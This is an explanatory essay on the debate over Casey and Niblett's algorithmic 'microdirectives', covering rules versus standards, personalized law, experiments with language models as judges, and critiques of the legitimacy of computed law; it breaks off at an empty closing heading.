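# The debate over Anthony J. Casey's microdirectives and automated, personalized law

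## What a microdirective is and how it differs from rival proposals

A microdirective is a specific legal command to one person in one situation. An algorithm derives it from a lawmaker's stated objective, normally before the person acts. The term comes from two law professors, Anthony J. Casey and Anthony Niblett, who expect microdirectives to replace the rules and standards that lawmakers now write. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has content that lawmakers fix before people act. A standard is a general phrase, such as "drive reasonably", that a judge interprets after the act. With microdirectives, a legislature would state only its goal for the roads, such as balancing safety against travel time, and a computer would calculate a speed for each driver at each moment and show it on her dashboard.

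Casey is a professor of law and economics at the University of Chicago Law School. His coauthor, Niblett, holds a research chair in law, economics and innovation at the University of Toronto and cofounded Blue J Legal, a start-up that applies machine learning to law. *The Death of Rules and Standards*, a 2015 working paper that the Indiana Law Journal published in 2017, argues that microdirectives, a new form of law, would have the advantages of both rules and standards without the drawbacks of either. A companion article, "Self-Driving Laws", came out in 2016.

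### What rules and standards cost

These costs come from Louis Kaplow's economic analysis of law in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes the two forms by whether the law's content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard. A rule costs more to write because lawmakers have to identify the relevant factors in advance, including those for situations that may never arise. A standard costs less to write but more to use, because each person has to guess what a judge will say and each judge has to work out the content afresh, though only for cases that actually occur. Which form costs less overall therefore depends largely on how often the situation comes up. Millions of people drive every day, so setting a speed limit in advance is worth the cost. For a rare and varied kind of accident, it may be cheaper to let a court decide afterwards.

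Lawmakers usually keep rules short to save the effort of writing them, but short rules fit many situations badly. A speed limit of 55 is over-inclusive because it forbids a harmless 60 on an empty, dry road, and under-inclusive because it permits a dangerous 50 on ice. Casey and Niblett (2021), in *Micro-Directives and Computational Merger Review*, give a real example from American competition law. Companies must notify the authorities of a planned merger if the deal and the parties exceed certain dollar thresholds. The authorities clear about 97 percent of the notified deals without asking for more information, so most of the paperwork and waiting serves little purpose. Yet a merger that creates a local monopoly in funeral services may fall below the thresholds. Moving the thresholds does not help, since lower ones catch more harmless deals and higher ones miss more harmful ones.

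Standards avoid the bad fit but create uncertainty. In the 1990s Montana dropped its numerical speed limit and required only that drivers go at a reasonable speed. Law professor John McGinnis recounts in Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* that the change led to a lot of litigation, and that the state's supreme court struck the law down because it gave drivers too little notice of their obligations. Judges may also disagree with one another, make mistakes, or judge an act more harshly because they know how it turned out.

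Kaplow also distinguished how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A rule can have a thousand clauses and a standard can be one simple test, so over-inclusion is a problem with simple rules that detailed ones need not share. On this view, a microdirective looks much like a rule with an enormous number of clauses, which would have been impractical to write or read before computers. Casey himself argued in a public lecture in February 2017, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, that the distinction between rules and standards lacks a coherent unifying principle and that new technology is making this more obvious.

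### From objective to command

The lawmaker first names the law's goals and gives each a weight, because goals compete. A faster road is usually more dangerous, for example, and speed also affects fuel use and pollution. In conventional lawmaking, a legislature can skip this step and enact a limit of 55 miles per hour without stating the limit's purpose. An algorithm requires the purpose to be specified before anyone acts, in a form that a programmer can turn into code.

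The computer then uses data to calculate the action that best serves the objective. Records of past journeys and accidents show which factors predict harm, and sensors detect which of those factors are present now. Casey and Niblett describe the result as a vast catalogue of specific commands, from which the system picks the one that fits. Their example, which Eliot (2020) quotes at length in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, is a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for a driver with twelve years of experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 in the afternoon. As conditions change, the system issues a different command under the same statute.

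Finally, the command has to reach the citizen in a form she can use. The full catalogue has too many branches for weather, traffic and time of day to be useful to her, so the system reduces it to a number or a coloured light. Eliot lists several ways this step could fail. An update may arrive late, and people may keep obeying the old command. Two commands may conflict, or someone may forge one.

In their 2019 essay *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, Casey and Niblett illustrate the progression with four ways of controlling an intersection. A yield sign is a standard: the driver decides whether it is safe to go, and a court may later review her decision. A stop sign is a clumsy rule, since she must stop even when the road is empty. An ordinary traffic light adapts the command to the moment, and a smart traffic light adapts it further using data on the actual traffic. The smart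 light is an early microdirective. The driver sees red or green and does not need to know how the signal was calculated.

A microdirective is still a command, so a citizen can disobey it and face a sanction. Casey and Niblett treat physical enforcement as a separate and more troubling possibility. In their example, a microdirective would only tell a surgeon not to perform an operation that the system classifies as negligent, whereas physical enforcement would switch off her equipment.

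### A worked speed limit

A small calculation shows what the weights do. The formula and all its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that driving a given stretch of road at speed v has a cost of

a/v + b·v²

The term a/v is the cost of time, which falls as speed rises, and a is the weight that the legislature gives to time. The term b·v² is the expected cost of accidents, and b combines the weight on safety with the measured danger of the road. The best speed is the one at which a little more speed saves exactly as much time cost as it adds in accident cost. Setting the derivative, −a/v² + 2b·v, to zero gives

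v³ = a/(2b)

Suppose a is 432,000 and b is 1 on a dry road. Then v³ is 216,000 and the speed limit v is 60. If rain raises b to 8, v³ falls to 27,000 and the dashboard shows a limit of 30.

In the same example, the total cost is 10,800 at 60 miles per hour on the dry road and 21,600 at 30 in the rain. Driving at 60 in the rain would bring the cost to 36,000. If it rains half the time and the legislature can set only one limit, the best choice is about 36 miles per hour, which is too slow for dry days and too fast for wet ones. The average cost is then about 10 percent higher than with two limits. A microdirective is meant to eliminate that extra cost, but the formula leaves out the expense of the sensors, software and monitoring, so it can't show whether the improvement would be worth it.

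If the legislature forgets about time and asks only for fewer accidents, then a is zero, only b·v² is left to minimise, and the best speed is zero. Casey and Niblett themselves warn that an algorithm told only to minimise accidents would forbid driving. People would notice that mistake at once, but a weight that is wrong by a third could go unnoticed, because it would still put a plausible number on every dashboard in the country. Critics have pressed hard on legitimacy, asking who should choose the weights and by what right.

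### Two sources of content

In the speed example, the computer pursues a stated objective directly. Casey and Niblett also describe a shortcut for fields where lawmakers cannot agree on an objective but are broadly content with how judges have been deciding cases. An algorithm learns from past cases how judges weigh the facts and predicts how they would decide a new one, and the government adopts the prediction as law. Their example is the distinction between an employee and an independent contractor. Hardly anyone could say in advance how much weight that distinction should give to tax revenue, employment and fairness, but courts have drawn it many times, and lawmakers may be able to rely on the pattern of those decisions instead.

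An algorithm that imitates judges makes the law more consistent by removing the effect of outlying judges, but it also stops the law from developing. Casey and Niblett concede that it would reproduce any bias that runs through the case law as a whole and would cut off its own supply of new decisions. They also concede that it would not suit a field whose purpose is shifting or one with few decided cases. They ask whether a defendant should pay full damages or 60 percent of them if the model finds that 60 percent of judges would hold her liable. Full liability would replace a 60 percent chance of losing with a certain loss, which would change what the parties would settle for. Partial liability would depart sharply from existing doctrine.

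Merger review shows how the two sources can diverge. American agencies received more than 30,000 notifications between 2001 and 2020, enough to train a model that predicts how the agencies would handle the next one. Such a model is useful only to people who think the agencies have mostly decided well. Those who think the agencies too lenient need a model trained on what happened to prices, output and new competitors after each merger, including mergers that nobody had to notify. That model is harder to build, and someone must decide which consequences count, a problem that imitating past decisions was meant to avoid. Separate evidence is needed to establish how accurately either kind of model predicts.

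### When the citizen learns the law

In Casey and Niblett's account, lawmakers can choose when the system delivers the command. It could announce the command as soon as it has the relevant facts, at the moment the command matters, when the citizen asks for it, or only after she has acted.

The last option, perverse as it sounds, responds to a problem in tax law. A taxpayer who knows exactly where the line is can stay just on the right side of it while defeating its purpose. A vague standard deters her, but it lets the government decide afterwards what the standard meant, and officials can use that freedom against people they dislike. Casey and Niblett take up an idea that the legal scholar Saul Levmore explored in 1999. In what they call precommitment, the government locks the objective and the algorithm in advance so that nobody can alter the outcome later. The taxpayer learns the result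 only after she has committed herself, so she cannot plan around the line.

| Form of law | When the government fixes the content | When the citizen learns it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Before the act | Before the act |
| Standard | After the act | After the act |
| Microdirective, delivered in advance | Before the act, through objective and algorithm | Before the act |
| Microdirective, revealed late | Before the act, through objective and algorithm | After the act |

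Casey and Niblett call revealing microdirectives late a partial solution and recommend it only where evasion is a bigger worry than uncertainty. This concession matters for their thesis because a taxpayer under a hidden microdirective is as uncertain about the law as one under a standard. In such fields the trade-off between clarity and flexibility remains, though with better protection against abuse by officials.

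### The same driver under three other proposals

Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat propose personalized law, in which legal duties, rights and sanctions vary with each person's characteristics. In the earlier example, any driver on the road would get a limit of 60 in the dry and 30 in the rain. Under personalized law, the limit depends on who is driving. A novice who is twice as dangerous at any speed has a b twice as large, which lowers her dry limit to about 48, while the experienced driver beside her may do 60. The state could print both limits on the drivers' licences and never change them, without using sensors or live calculation. A smart traffic light, by contrast, adapts to circumstances but treats every driver alike. The two ideas overlap where a microdirective takes personal traits into account, as the one for the driver with twelve years of experience does. In 2019 Casey and Niblett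 described the microdirective as the extreme form of personalization. Objections to treating people differently therefore apply to microdirectives only to the extent that these use personal data, but they challenge the central idea of Ben-Shahar and Porat's proposal.

Benjamin Alarie, who has written with Niblett on predicting tax cases by machine learning, makes a broader claim. His "legal singularity" is a future in which computation makes the law functionally complete, so that practically any legal question can be answered immediately. Weber (2023), a critic, describes it as a seamless legal order in which anyone can enter the facts of a completed or contemplated action and receive the law's answer. Our driver could ask about her speed, but also whether she may deduct the cost of the trip from her taxes or who pays if her brakes fail. The underlying statutes might still be ordinary rules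 and standards, provided that a machine could reliably say how each applies. A town could have microdirectives for traffic without reaching a legal singularity if the rest of its law remained uncertain. The two ideas overlap where machines imitate past judges, since a good enough prediction of the law can then become the law.

John McGinnis and Steven Wasick leave out that last step in *Law's Algorithm* (2014). They start from the same fall in the cost of information but expect it to favour standards. The chief drawback of a standard is that people cannot tell what it requires, and better search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. In their version, the legislature keeps the words "reasonable speed", and an app in the car estimates what speed a court would accept, given the road, the weather and the hour. The app may well show 30, the same number as the microdirective. A driver who goes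 at 35 breaks the law if 30 is a microdirective, but if 30 is only the app's forecast, she can still try to persuade a judge that 35 was reasonable.

McGinnis and Wasick also foresee more "dynamic rules", which adjust to data by a formula the lawmaker has written out in full. The United States has had one since 1981, when Congress tied income tax brackets to inflation so that rising prices would no longer push people into higher brackets. Another example would be a statute that set a speed limit of 60 and halved it whenever rain gauges passed a certain mark. Legislators can read such a formula and vote on it, whereas with a microdirective they vote on the objective and the algorithm supplies the formula.

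### A forecast and a recommendation

Casey and Niblett say both that microdirectives will come and that they would improve the law, and the two claims need separate support. They can support the forecast with precursors. *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett 2017) describes car insurers that install a device in the customer's car and adjust her premium to the way she drives. The customer has agreed to that, however. In the same article, Casey and Niblett say the public-law version is years away, and they expect it to develop more slowly than contracts because people are warier of constant monitoring by a government.

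The forecast has also narrowed over time. The abstract of Casey and Niblett's *The Death of Rules and Standards* predicts that the trade-off between rules and standards will disappear. By 2019 they allowed that conventional lawmaking may endure wherever people disagree about a law's purpose. Their example was criminal sentencing, where retribution and deterrence call for different data and different sentences. In 2021 they identified stating a precise objective as the greatest hurdle to automated merger review, ahead of technology and data. The remaining forecast is more believable because it covers only fields with an agreed and measurable aim, such as traffic.

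The recommendation to adopt microdirectives rests on the promise of law that is more precise, more consistent and less biased. Even the founding articles include the condition that the consequences for morality, privacy and autonomy should be dealt with before microdirectives arrive. The forecast does not guarantee that this will happen first. A government might adopt microdirectives because they are cheap to run, using weights that nobody has examined. A public that dislikes being watched might also reject a system that would have saved lives.

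## Whether AI can produce the right directive

A speed limit shown on a dashboard can be wrong because it differs from what a court would have called a reasonable speed, or because it balances safety against travel time differently from the legislature. Most tests of legal AI measure agreement with courts, although machines are probably better at serving a stated goal than at matching courts' decisions. In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, a review of Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023), Alschner (2024) points out that traffic data are plentiful and easy to observe, whereas the facts that decide lawsuits are often missing from any dataset. He thinks AI predicts very well in fields with abundant data but poorly in law.

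### Predicting past rulings

Aidid and Alarie take their proof of concept from American tax law. The economic substance doctrine lets courts deny a tax benefit when a transaction changed little apart from the tax bill. Their models predict outcomes under this doctrine with more than 90 percent accuracy, a figure that Markou (2026) examines critically in *Engineered Autopoiesis*. This accuracy figure measures how often a model, given the facts of a case, correctly predicts which side the court favoured. A court that had misapplied the doctrine in the same way for years would be easy to predict, so a high score is no evidence that the rulings were right. The score also comes from disputes that reached a judge, while a microdirective would have to cover the many transactions that nobody litigates.

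Accuracy figures also need a baseline. If the government won 85 percent of cases of a certain type, a model that always predicted a government win would be 85 percent accurate without analyzing any of them. *Predicting the Court* found a version of this problem when it tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment rather than analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

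Even a good forecast is only a probability, whereas the legal singularity is supposed to provide certainty. Alschner gives the example of a model that correctly classifies four out of five workers as employees or contractors. Its user gets a best guess, which lawyers already provide.

The difference matters once a government turns the forecast into a command. Casey and Niblett's puzzle about a defendant whom 60 percent of judges would hold liable shows why. They don't specify an amount, so suppose the claim is for $100,000 and there are 100 identical claims.

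| Who decides | Claimants paid | Amount each receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60 | $100,000 | $6 million |
| Algorithm, full liability | 100 | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Algorithm, 60 percent liability | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million |

Full liability raises the total by two thirds without any change in the law of negligence. A company that weighs only the expected cost would also spend up to $100,000 on a precaution that averted such a claim, compared with $60,000 under human judges. If a trial under human judges costs each side $10,000, the claimant would settle for anything above $50,000 and the defendant would pay anything below $70,000, but under full liability they would have nothing to bargain over. And if the share of judges who would find liability fell from 51 to 49 percent, the payment would drop from $100,000 to zero.

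Awarding $60,000 every time leaves the total awarded and the incentive to take care unchanged, but under existing doctrine a careless defendant owes full damages and a careful one owes nothing. Casey and Niblett leave the choice open. The answer may depend partly on where the 60 percent comes from. If the model lacks a fact that a judge would have, such as whether the driver was on the phone, the remedy is to obtain that fact. If judges who know all the facts still split 60 to 40, more data will not help, and somebody has to decide what the law should be.

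Casey and Niblett concede four limits on building law from past rulings: shifting objectives, inherited bias, no new cases and thin data. These limits can make one another worse. A field with few decisions would normally acquire more over time, but not if the algorithm settles every dispute. Casey and Niblett add in a footnote that disagreement among judges may be useful because it allows legal experimentation. A programmer could imitate this by building random variation into the system, but Casey and Niblett suspect that citizens would accept arbitrary differences less readily from a machine than from a judge who gives reasons.

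### Extending the law to new facts

Simon Deakin and Christopher Markou, two scholars of law and technology, think the loss involves more than a shortage of data. They say legal reasoning does two things. First, it corrects errors through appeals and repeated litigation, much as a machine-learning system adjusts itself when its predictions are wrong. They call this backpropagation, after the method used to train neural networks, and accept that machines can model it. Second, lawyers extend old categories to cover facts that no earlier court had seen, and sometimes break with a precedent while applying it. Deakin and Markou call this forward-propagation and argue that prediction from past data cannot reproduce it.

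If a model trained on cases about plumbers and taxi drivers is used to decide whether someone who delivers meals through an app is an employee, its answer will assume that the old factors keep their old weights. A court might instead decide that control by an app's rating system counts as supervision, and so change what "supervision" means for everyone. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, add that treating judgments as outputs computed from fixed rules ignores the political, economic and cultural pressures that make law evolve. Markou cites a related observation by Binns that a new ruling can immediately overturn an old one, whereas one new data point barely changes a model trained on thousands.

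Frank Pasquale, a law professor, raises an objection that would apply however accurate the software became. His *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019) argues that people are owed reasons in ordinary language from a person who takes responsibility for them. Replacing judges with software, he says, only moves responsibility to the programmers. He accepts chatbots issuing fishing licences and welcomes software that helps lawyers, but he opposes software that replaces lawyers or officials where judgment is needed.

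Aidid and Alarie reply to these critics in *The Legal Singularity*. In Markou's summary, they first accuse the critics of defending complexity for its own sake, which suits lawyers and leaves ordinary people with a minor role. They add that judges who experiment do so with somebody's life, liberty or property. They then cite studies of American federal courts in which human reasoning produced predictable injustices, particularly for women and people of colour. Finally, they say that computational law uses the same established rules and facts as a traditional judge.

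The point about who bears the burden of legal experiments is strong, and Pasquale's approach does little for somebody who cannot afford a lawyer. The point about shared materials is weaker, since Deakin and Markou are concerned with cases where people dispute the rule, the facts or whether the rule fits the facts. Both sides also argued mainly about systems that learn from labelled outcomes. Alschner was surprised that a book published in 2023 said so little about language models.

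### Language models in the judge's place

Older outcome predictors need many decided cases, each with a label showing who won, and can handle only the type of dispute they learned from. A language model doesn't need this labelled data, because a user can give it a statute, a few precedents and the facts, and ask it to apply the statute's words. A legislature could therefore keep a phrase like "drive reasonably" and have a model turn it into a command, even in a field with almost no case law. If lawmakers changed their minds, they could rewrite the phrase instead of waiting for new cases. If the models apply the words well, this would largely address two of the limits that Casey and Niblett conceded, thin data and shifting objectives.

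In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study by other researchers. The materials varied in whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction, and in whether the defendant came across as remorseful or defiant. Precedent is legally relevant, but the experiment assumed that sympathy for the defendant is not.

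GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character, whereas the judges did roughly the reverse. The contrast was sharpest when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o then upheld the conviction every time, law students did so about 91 percent of the time, and judges about 40 percent. In the paper's 2026 published version, Posner and Saran describe trying to make the model decide more like a judge. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy, and later told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges do and should look beyond formal rules. When told to reason as a realist, it still upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to justify the result.

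This experiment bears on Binns's point because a single precedent in the model's materials was enough to change its decisions, while one new case would hardly change an outcome predictor's results. However, the sample of thirty-one judges, spread over four versions, was small, and GPT-4o worked from summaries because the full documents were too long for it. Newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro read the full documents and still decided more like students than judges.

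Posner and Saran's later experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (2026), is closer to everyday law and compares a rule directly with a standard. It used a car accident case that 61 federal judges had considered in a study by Klerman and Spamann. The victim had suffered $750,000 of harm such as pain and disfigurement. Kansas law capped her damages for that harm at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judge had to choose which state's law applied. Half the versions were set in a Wyoming court, which follows the rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies. The other half were set in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. The experimenters took that to mean the state where both parties lived.

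GPT-5 decided eight versions of the case 25 times each and gave the designated answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92 and GPT-4o 90, while two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, scored 50. GPT-4.1 did so by always following the standard and never the rule. The 200 runs are repeated answers from one model rather than the views of 200 independent judges, but that would appeal to a government that wants consistent commands. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* likewise found that GPT, Gemini and Claude varied much less in their sentences than 123 retired judges did on the same two fictional cases.

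It is less clear that the judges were wrong. They seem to have disliked the cap, applying it in 31 percent of cases when the designated answers called for 46 percent. They avoided it more often under the standard, which gave them more discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer. They also report that in 2019, after the judges had taken part in the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it infringed the right to a jury trial, which supports Deakin and Markou. GPT-5 would have applied the cap whenever the materials required it. Most people ordinarily want that from an official, but a legal system staffed entirely by such officials would have had to wait for the legislature to remove the cap.

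Katz and Zamir (2026) found the same rigidity in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants, who included judges, balanced the rule against the justice of the case, but GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored justice when told to follow the law.

Other tests suggest caution, particularly about standards. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports three studies in which models were a meaningful stand-in for lay people's views of what is reasonable. But negligence also depends on what people should do, which may differ from what they usually do, and the article leaves that judgment to humans. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models with people on the ordinary meaning of legal terms and found at best a moderate correlation. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not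 yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

Skilled advocacy may sway a model too. Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much the quality of the advocate changes a model's decision, and Scottish Legal News' *Study* reports that every major model they tested was susceptible. Some openness to argument is desirable in a judge, but a party should not win because it could afford the better brief. This danger mainly concerns automated courts, since a driver receiving a speed limit has no advocate.

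Those courts would also have agreed or settled facts and a written argument from each side, as the model did in both of Posner and Saran's experiments. A system that commands a driver before she acts has to establish the facts itself in seconds, from sensors and records, with nobody to point out a mistake. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore strong evidence that it can apply law to known facts, but very little evidence that it can do the rest of the task.

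### Advice, arbitration and commands from the state

Much of the legal AI in use gives advice, which the client may ignore. One example is Blue J, which Alarie and Niblett cofounded. Alarie, its chief executive, says on his website that he founded it in 2015 to commercialise research on predicting legal outcomes. It now sells generative AI for tax research to more than 5,000 organisations, including Big Four accounting firms. This change suggests that customers will pay for well-researched answers to tax questions, not only for predictions of court outcomes. Both men have a financial interest in the success of legal AI, so their forecasts warrant some caution.

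Advice of this kind can be very good. Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what wrote them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75 percent of nearly 3,000 comparisons. Software has also begun to prepare cases. According to Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, the firm Garfield AI won in court without a lawyer overseeing the work before trial, and the client paid less than $1,000.

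Arbitration goes further, because the parties agree in advance to accept the outcome. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* profiles Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan who is developing an AI arbitrator as head of the American Arbitration Association, a private body that administers disputes. The association introduced it in November 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews the award. The start-up Fortuna Arbitration sells a rival, Arbitrus.ai, which its executives argue for in *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025). Two companies that want a quick, cheap answer may sensibly accept a somewhat higher risk of error, but consent is less meaningful when one side is a consumer who never read the arbitration clause.

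Judges have mostly used AI as an aid. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) recounts how Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew and put the answer in his judgment. In the United States, Judge Kevin Newsom has consulted language models about the meaning of key terms in at least two opinions. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, thinks judges' present options are unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, for testing the leading models. Some judges may already have delegated more than a summary. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports that a federal court upheld the immunity of a judge accused of using AI to produce an entire ruling.

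A microdirective would be a command from the state, which citizens could not ignore like advice or decline in advance like arbitration. An error rate that is acceptable in those settings may therefore be too high for microdirectives. A tax adviser who is right nine times out of ten may be well worth her fee, since the client can get a second opinion on anything important. A tax authority that gave wrong, binding commands to one taxpayer in ten would need a larger appeal system than the one it replaced. Success in advice and arbitration shows that the technology is capable, but not that it is accurate enough to bind people who never agreed to it.

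### When people change to suit the law

All these tests also assume that the people under the law stay as they are. Jordan Barry, John William Hatfield and Scott Duke Kominers object that personalized law gives people a reason to change their traits to earn lighter duties. In the earlier example, a novice driver had a limit of 48 miles per hour and an experienced one 60. The novice might take lessons to qualify for the higher limit, which would make the roads safer, but she might instead let a friend drive her car to add recorded miles, and qualify without becoming a safer driver. The incentive can also discourage real improvement, since a law that demanded more care from highly trained surgeons would give a surgeon some reason to skip the training.

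By 2019, before Barry and his coauthors published their article, Casey and Niblett had recognised the problem. They argue that such changes are sometimes welcome, and they imagine traffic systems that reward safer drivers with open lanes or green lights. Where evasion is the greater worry, they again propose revealing the directive late.

Delayed revelation makes it harder for people to stop just short of a threshold, but it does less to keep them from manipulating their traits. If the surgeon knows that more training means a stricter standard of care, that is reason enough to avoid training, even without knowing the exact standard. The government could hide that link only by concealing which traits count, but then the novice driver would not know that lessons could help her. Gaming would also make a model trained on honest records less accurate once the law began to rely on it, because recorded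 miles indicate skill only while drivers have no reason to fake them.

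## Whether automated directives would be legitimate law

Even if a system calculated every speed limit without error, somebody would still need to decide what the limits are for, and a driver could still ask why she should obey a number no official had chosen. Both are questions of legitimacy, meaning whether a command has a rightful claim to obedience, and better data cannot settle them.

### Who sets the objective

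In their 2019 essay, Casey and Niblett treat the need to state an objective as the most likely obstacle to microdirectives but also as an advantage, because conventional law hides disagreement about its purpose. When a legislature passes a vague statute, judges have to supply the purpose, and a judge may pursue aims that no voter approved and that she never discloses. Casey and Niblett say this reduces democratic accountability, and they ask whether a law is legitimate if nobody can identify its purpose.

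Their main example is bail. In most American jurisdictions a judge must weigh the risk that a defendant will flee or commit another crime against the burden of jailing him. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that using machine-learning estimates of that risk could have reduced both detentions and crime. But they conceded that the judges might have had other goals. If so, some of the judges' apparent mistakes were policy choices that the public never had a chance to debate.

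Vagueness can also help legislators agree. Two parties that want a speed limit for different reasons, one to save lives and the other to save fuel, can both vote for 55 miles per hour even if they would never agree on how much weight to give each goal. If the law had to specify those weights, they might pass nothing.

Gregory Klass, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that legislators could supply the weights in advance even if they agreed. *Tailoring ex Machina* (Klass 2022) criticises Ben-Shahar and Porat, but its argument applies to any scheme in which legislators set the goals and leave the rest to programmers and statisticians. Klass argues that people discover what they want partly by working out how to get it, and that good lawmakers revise or abandon their first goals along the way. For example, a legislature might weigh only safety against travel time, and the finished system might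 send lorries past a hospital at high speed all night because accidents there are rare. The legislators may realise only then that they also care about noise.

Klass's conclusion that algorithmic lawmaking is incompatible with this kind of reasoning seems too strong. A legislature could ask for trial commands, study them and change the weights before any command became binding. Precommitment would not prevent this, since nobody would yet have acted under the law. But trials would help only if legislators took part in them and understood the results. Klass also warns that algorithmic lawmaking would make misconduct in the legislative process harder to detect.

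A list of weighted goals may also suit some moral views better than others. Ben-Shahar and Porat present personalized law as a precision tool for whatever goal a lawmaker chooses. Eidenmueller (2022) disagrees in *Why Personalized Law?*, saying it fits best with welfarism, the view that laws should be judged by their effect on people's well-being. Someone who thinks criminals should get what they deserve, whatever the consequences, will not want desert weighed against other goals. A programmer could make desert a fixed constraint instead, but the legislature would still have to say what each offender deserves. Casey and Niblett end their essay by asking whether law should aim at good consequences or follow a more duty-based approach, and leave the question open.

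### "The death of law"

In *The Death of Law?* (2021), Timothy Endicott of Oxford and Karen Yeung of Birmingham assume for the sake of argument that the technology works, but argue that what Casey and Niblett call a new form of law would not be law at all. Endicott and Yeung hold that law governs through general rules and general powers, such as the power to make a will. If commands to particular people replaced these, they argue, society would be under "technological management", which they consider a third opposite of the rule of law, alongside dictatorship and anarchy.

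Endicott and Yeung do not idealise rules. They call a government arbitrary when it fails to respond to the reasons that ought to guide it, and they accept that every general rule is somewhat arbitrary, because it catches cases that the reason behind it does not cover. But an official who applies a rule can at least point to something other than her own will. Their argument against replacing rules has five steps:

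1. The state ought to respect people's responsibility for their own lives, and it ought to govern responsibly.
2. People can take responsibility only for what they do themselves. The state must therefore let them decide and act for themselves "in certain crucial respects". This is the principle of private agency.
3. Citizens can hold a government responsible only if it acts for reasons. Officials and institutions must therefore make certain crucial decisions themselves, for reasons that they can show to the public. This is the principle of public agency.
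4. When the state makes a computed result binding, neither the citizen nor an official has decided its content in this way.
5. The state may therefore use computed commands only where neither principle requires a human decision.

Most defenders of microdirectives could accept the first three steps but might dispute the fourth. A legislature that debates and enacts an objective does act for reasons. Endicott and Yeung think this is too little, because the state would be responsible mainly for ordering people to obey whatever the machine produced. The extent of the state's responsibility surely depends on how much the objective settles. A legislature that has weighed deaths against travel time has decided most of what is controversial about a speed limit, but telling a computer to "promote justice" would decide almost nothing.

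The claim that microdirectives are not general is also debatable. An algorithm that gives the same command to everyone in the same situation is general in one sense, and on Kaplow's view it could be a rule with many clauses. But citizens may be unable to read those clauses, and officials may be unable to cite them as their reason for acting. The charge that law would die is therefore more convincing against a system that nobody can follow than against a published formula, such as the one that ties tax brackets to inflation.

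### Cases that pass and cases that fail

Endicott and Yeung oppose only the indiscriminate use of computed commands. They would probably allow a computer to replace the driving examiner by comparing a learner's driving with the population's, since this would not disrespect the learner and would avoid an examiner's foibles.

Endicott and Yeung are also open to replacing the blood alcohol limit. A fixed limit gives a police officer with a breathalyser a clear ground for stopping a driver, but people react to alcohol differently. A ban on driving while "unduly dangerous" would fit the law's purpose better, but it would leave drivers subject to an officer's opinion. A computer that assessed each person's driving as it happened could be both precise and well fitted to the purpose. They mention privacy as a possible drawback but think the system need not violate either principle. Smart traffic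 lights are even easier to justify, because nobody needs a reasoned public decision about which lane goes first.

Endicott and Yeung say that people should have the vote simply as members of the community, even though a computer might judge each person's maturity more accurately than a uniform voting age does. A single voting age expresses the community's refusal to rank its members by the quality of their judgment, and personalized voting rules would rank them that way, however accurately.

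Endicott and Yeung's objection to computed wills responds to a proposal by Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz, not Casey and Niblett. Porat and Strahilevitz suggested using data about a person who died without a will to infer who she would have wanted as her heirs. Endicott and Yeung point out that a sufficiently good prediction could replace wills altogether, and they think this would misunderstand what a will is. An owner disposes of her property by making a will, and the law gives effect to that act, whatever her preferences were. If a computer sent a woman's uncle a present that she would have liked to give him, he would have nothing to thank her for. For the same reason, a computer should not marry two people because it predicts that they would be happy together. Software may suggest a partner or draft a will, since the person still decides.

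This objection has little force against a speed limit shown on a driver's dashboard. A person making a will exercises a legal power, while a microdirective normally imposes a duty. The driver had no legal power to set her own limit under the old law either, and she can still decide whether to obey. Tailored duties might even leave people freer, because a restriction on a few people could sometimes replace a ban on everyone, a point Endicott and Yeung credit to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz.

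The drink-driving example also supports Casey and Niblett. Somebody has to decide how much danger is "undue", which is the same kind of judgment as weighing safety against time. If Endicott and Yeung would let a computer apply the answer, they seem to accept that, at least on the roads, a legislature can satisfy the principle of public agency by setting the standard. They say they cannot give a complete list of the decisions that people must make themselves, so a lawmaker considering microdirectives for tax or negligence can reason from their examples but has no test that would settle the matter.

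### Predicting a judgment instead of making one

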